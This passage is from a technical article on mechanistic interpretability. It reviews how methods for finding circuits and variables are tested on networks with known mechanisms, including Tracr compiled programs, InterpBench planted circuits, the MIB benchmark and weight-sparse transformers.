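Each approach relies on an assumption that makes some claims about the network or its data:

| Assumption | What it selects in the AND network | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A short description, with few pieces needed for the output | The total | The output changes when "unneeded" pieces are removed together |
| Sparsity, with few pieces needed for the layer's activations | The two inputs | The network ignores much of what the pieces reconstruct |
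| Independent factors | The two inputs, if they are separate coin flips | The factors depend on one another in the data |
| The layer's own units | Whichever units the network has | Random mixtures of units do as well on the same tests |

Sparsity can be partly measured. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token, and raise the loss by only 2.9%. The loss would have risen much more if the network relied equally on all its neurons.

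Researchers' preferences determine how much accuracy they give up for a shorter description and whether they preserve the network's output or its activations. These preferences matter less if changing them has little effect on the result. A researcher can test this by varying the penalties over a wide range and checking whether the method finds the same parts. Braun and colleagues' method did badly on this test because it recovered the expected parts only for a narrow range of settings.

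Another test is whether the pieces are useful for something they weren't optimised for. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as a colon, changing its writing direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. They compared this with LoRA, a standard way of training a small change to the weights. LoRA had fewer side effects on unrelated text than the edit when trained on 947 examples, but more when trained on 10. The edit shows that at least one piece can be changed predictably, though the researchers chose a task for which they had found specialised pieces.

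Further training could provide a broader test. In the AND network, deleting one input piece makes the output ignore x₁, which can't be done by strengthening or weakening the total and difference pieces. But doubling the influence of both inputs only requires strengthening the total piece, whereas both input pieces would have to change. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing each training update to a real network as a combination of changes to its pieces. It would be evidence for the VPD pieces if updates for many different tasks mostly strengthened or weakened a few of them, and the same updates looked more complicated in terms of neurons or random pieces. This evidence wouldn't depend on a preference for short descriptions of the original network.

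## Trying the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Ordinary trained networks have no known correct set of parts against which to check a proposed set. Researchers can instead build a network to implement an algorithm they chose, then check whether an interpretability method recovers that algorithm. The designer specifies the parts of such a network independently of the method being tested.

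### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do. An operation that changes each position's value separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

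One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 wherever the token is "x", and a head then averages these values over the current and earlier positions. On the input x, a, c, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is "x", and one holds the running fraction.

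The designer knows what every weight is for, but these networks are an easy test. Most weights are zero, no two variables overlap, and every variable lies along the network's axes, so a method that only looked at single coordinates could find the variables. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes or compressing the residual stream to make the networks more realistic.

However, compression can change the mechanism. One experiment froze a compiled sorting network's weights and trained only a linear map that squeezed its residual stream into fewer dimensions, with the goal of matching the original's output at every layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The original had a separate direction for each position a token could move to, while the compressed version seemed to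 store that position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network's mechanism exactly.

### Training a network to carry a planted circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to carry known circuits. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. The researchers assigned each step of the algorithm to particular heads or MLPs and trained the network with three penalties:

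- *Behaviour*: the network should give the right answer.
- *Interchange*: swapping an assigned part's activation between inputs should have the effect that the algorithm predicts.
- *Strictness*: swapping any other part's activation should not change the answer.

Without the strictness penalty, parts outside the circuit still affected the output. The 16 program-based networks in the main evaluation passed every swap of both kinds on held-out data.

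Gupta and colleagues scored each method on how well it ranked all the connections in a network by how likely they were to belong to the circuit. Their measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen planted connection ranks above a randomly chosen unplanted one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

One of the methods, *ACDC*, works backwards from the output and drops each connection whose replacement makes little difference. *Edge attribution patching* is faster because it estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with a′ from a slope:

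estimated effect = (a − a′) × (slope of the metric at a).

The slope-based estimate fails where the output has levelled off. If the output is min(1, h) and h falls from 3 to 0, the output drops from 1 to 0, but the estimate is zero because the slope at h = 3 is zero. A variant that uses *integrated gradients* averages the slope between the two values of h. The average here is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1.

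ACDC did best overall, though its lead over integrated gradients was not statistically significant. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching about 91% of the time. Gupta and colleagues found very small slopes in the networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap succeeded. Plain attribution patching may therefore have done badly partly because of how they planted the circuits.

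The known mechanisms are also less certain than they seem. Replacing any one part outside the circuit with its average changed at most 9% of a network's answers. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside parts with their averages at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. After the same replacement, a network that reports the fraction of "x" tokens no longer gave any answer within 0.05 of the correct value.

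So either a correct circuit can fail a standard faithfulness test, or the planted circuit was not the whole mechanism. The strictness penalty had swapped outside parts only one at a time, so the others could compensate for the swapped part. To discourage this, the team swapped random groups of outside parts for 69 later networks.

These networks are unsuitable for testing SAEs because each performs a single task and has few features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests cross-layer transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLPs used to build attribution graphs, on a toy network with a known logical mechanism. The transcoders could match the network's behaviour while representing a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

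Suppose, for example, that the first MLP copies x into h and the second copies h into y. A cross-layer feature that reads x can write to both MLPs' outputs, so the transcoder needs no feature for the second step. The reconstruction is exact and uses fewer features, but the graph has an arrow from x to y and none from h to y. Setting h to zero in the original network would expose the mistake, because y would also become zero.

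### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm. It uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both tracks include indirect-object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. The variable track adds RAVEL, which tests facts about cities. Only one network in the benchmark has a planted circuit: a small transformer trained in the style of InterpBench to identify indirect objects.

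For the four language models there is no answer key, so the circuit track scores behaviour. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a proportion k of the connections, the scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

both taken from k = 0 to 1. A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well even when small. A low CMD means that they behave like the full model, including its mistakes. The table compares some methods on the planted circuit and on indirect objects in GPT-2:

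| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of activations, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method is slow, so they may have used too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together. ACDC also intervenes on connections, but it leaves out those it has already rejected while it tests the rest.

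The two columns come from different networks, so the difference between them could be due to the networks or to the measures. We therefore can't conclude from it that matching a model's behaviour is a poor guide to its real circuit. Computing CMD on the planted network as well would help to separate these explanations.

Even the method with the best AUROC can select many wrong connections. Suppose 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, and a method selects 80% of those and 30% of the rest. Its AUROC could be 0.81, but it would return 16 correct connections and 294 wrong ones.

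The variable track has no planted mechanisms. Its scores are interchange intervention accuracies for variables that the researchers think a model might use. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B in the best layer:

| Method | Position of the correct choice | Whether to carry a one | A city's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 91% | 65% | 64% |
| Selected coordinates | 73% | 58% | 59% |
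| Selected SAE features | 65% | 55% | 57% |
| The whole activation vector | 68% | 45% | 53% |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. SAE features generally did no better than the coordinates of the activation vector. This fits the results of Arora and colleagues, although the benchmark's coordinates are mostly residual stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.

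A low score in this track could mean that the method failed or that the model has no such variable. Mueller and colleagues mention both possibilities for the carry. A more flexible map later appeared to find the carry, probably as a parasite feature. Testing the method on a model with a planted carry variable would remove the ambiguity.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. Combining several circuit-finding methods raised the best CPR on GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. A method that scores whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen 2.5, so its success on GPT-2 did not carry over to Qwen 2.5. None of the new circuit methods has a reported score on the planted circuit.

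In the variable track, one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. These gains are hard to interpret because the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained scored perfectly even on untrained networks.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

Unlike networks with planted circuits, the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues learned their circuits in training. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They then learned which nodes they could replace with their average values while the model still did a given task. Every remaining weight is easy to inspect, but there is no known circuit to compare a proposed one against, so the evidence for it consists of ablations, patching and predictions.

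The best predictions concern a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would make it treat a flat list as nested. Both predictions held in the full model, and the long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

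That is stronger evidence than a high score from the pruned circuit, because pruning can create a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on short stories and usually found smaller circuits in sparse models, as Gao and colleagues had. But Drori also pruned a model for the nonsense task of continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

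Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.

Drori then pruned a model on sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only Mia's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the pruned circuits had learned this shortcut, unlike the full model. When both people had the same gender, these circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

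Drori replaced the missing nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results therefore don't refute the bracket circuit, whose predictions held without pruning, but they show that a small, readable circuit with a low error can misrepresent the network it came from.

It is also uncertain how much sparse networks reveal about dense ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model together with *bridges*, maps that convert its activations into a dense model's and back. Changing the sparse model's signal for quote type and sending the change across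 a bridge made the dense model much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. Changing a second signal, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. But the researchers trained the bridges to make the models interchangeable, so these results don't show that the dense model uses the same circuit.

### From built-in mechanisms to learned ones

Planted circuits are much more concentrated than the learned circuits researchers have studied. In the InterpBench network for indirect objects, swapping the activation of a typical circuit part changed the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2 Small, Gupta and colleagues found that swapping a part of the corresponding circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside it (leaving out the first MLP). Some parts outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. A method could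 therefore easily separate the planted circuit's parts from the rest of the network and still fail to do the same in GPT-2.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover these simple circuits won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. That is reasonable if the cause of the failure is also present in ordinary networks. The transcoders' shortcut is such a cause, because any objective that rewards using few features can favour it. Ordinary networks may not have the tiny slopes that hampered attribution patching. Lindner and colleagues accept that some methods could depend on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack.

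They call success a "minimum bar". It shows that a method can find a clean mechanism made of the kind of part it looks for, but not what the method returns when no such mechanism exists. Drori's nonsense task tests the second case, and a benchmark could include similar tasks alongside its planted circuits.

An answer key can also be too strict. Suppose one designer builds the AND network from a program that stores each input separately and then adds them. Another starts from a program that stores the inputs' total and difference but uses only the total, then rotates the axes by 45 degrees. Both can end up with the same weights, but the first answer key lists h₁ and h₂, and the second lists g₁ and g₂. No method that examines only the finished network can match both keys, so a benchmark should give credit for any description that predicts the same effects of interventions, unless the designer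 can say what else makes the planted description correct.
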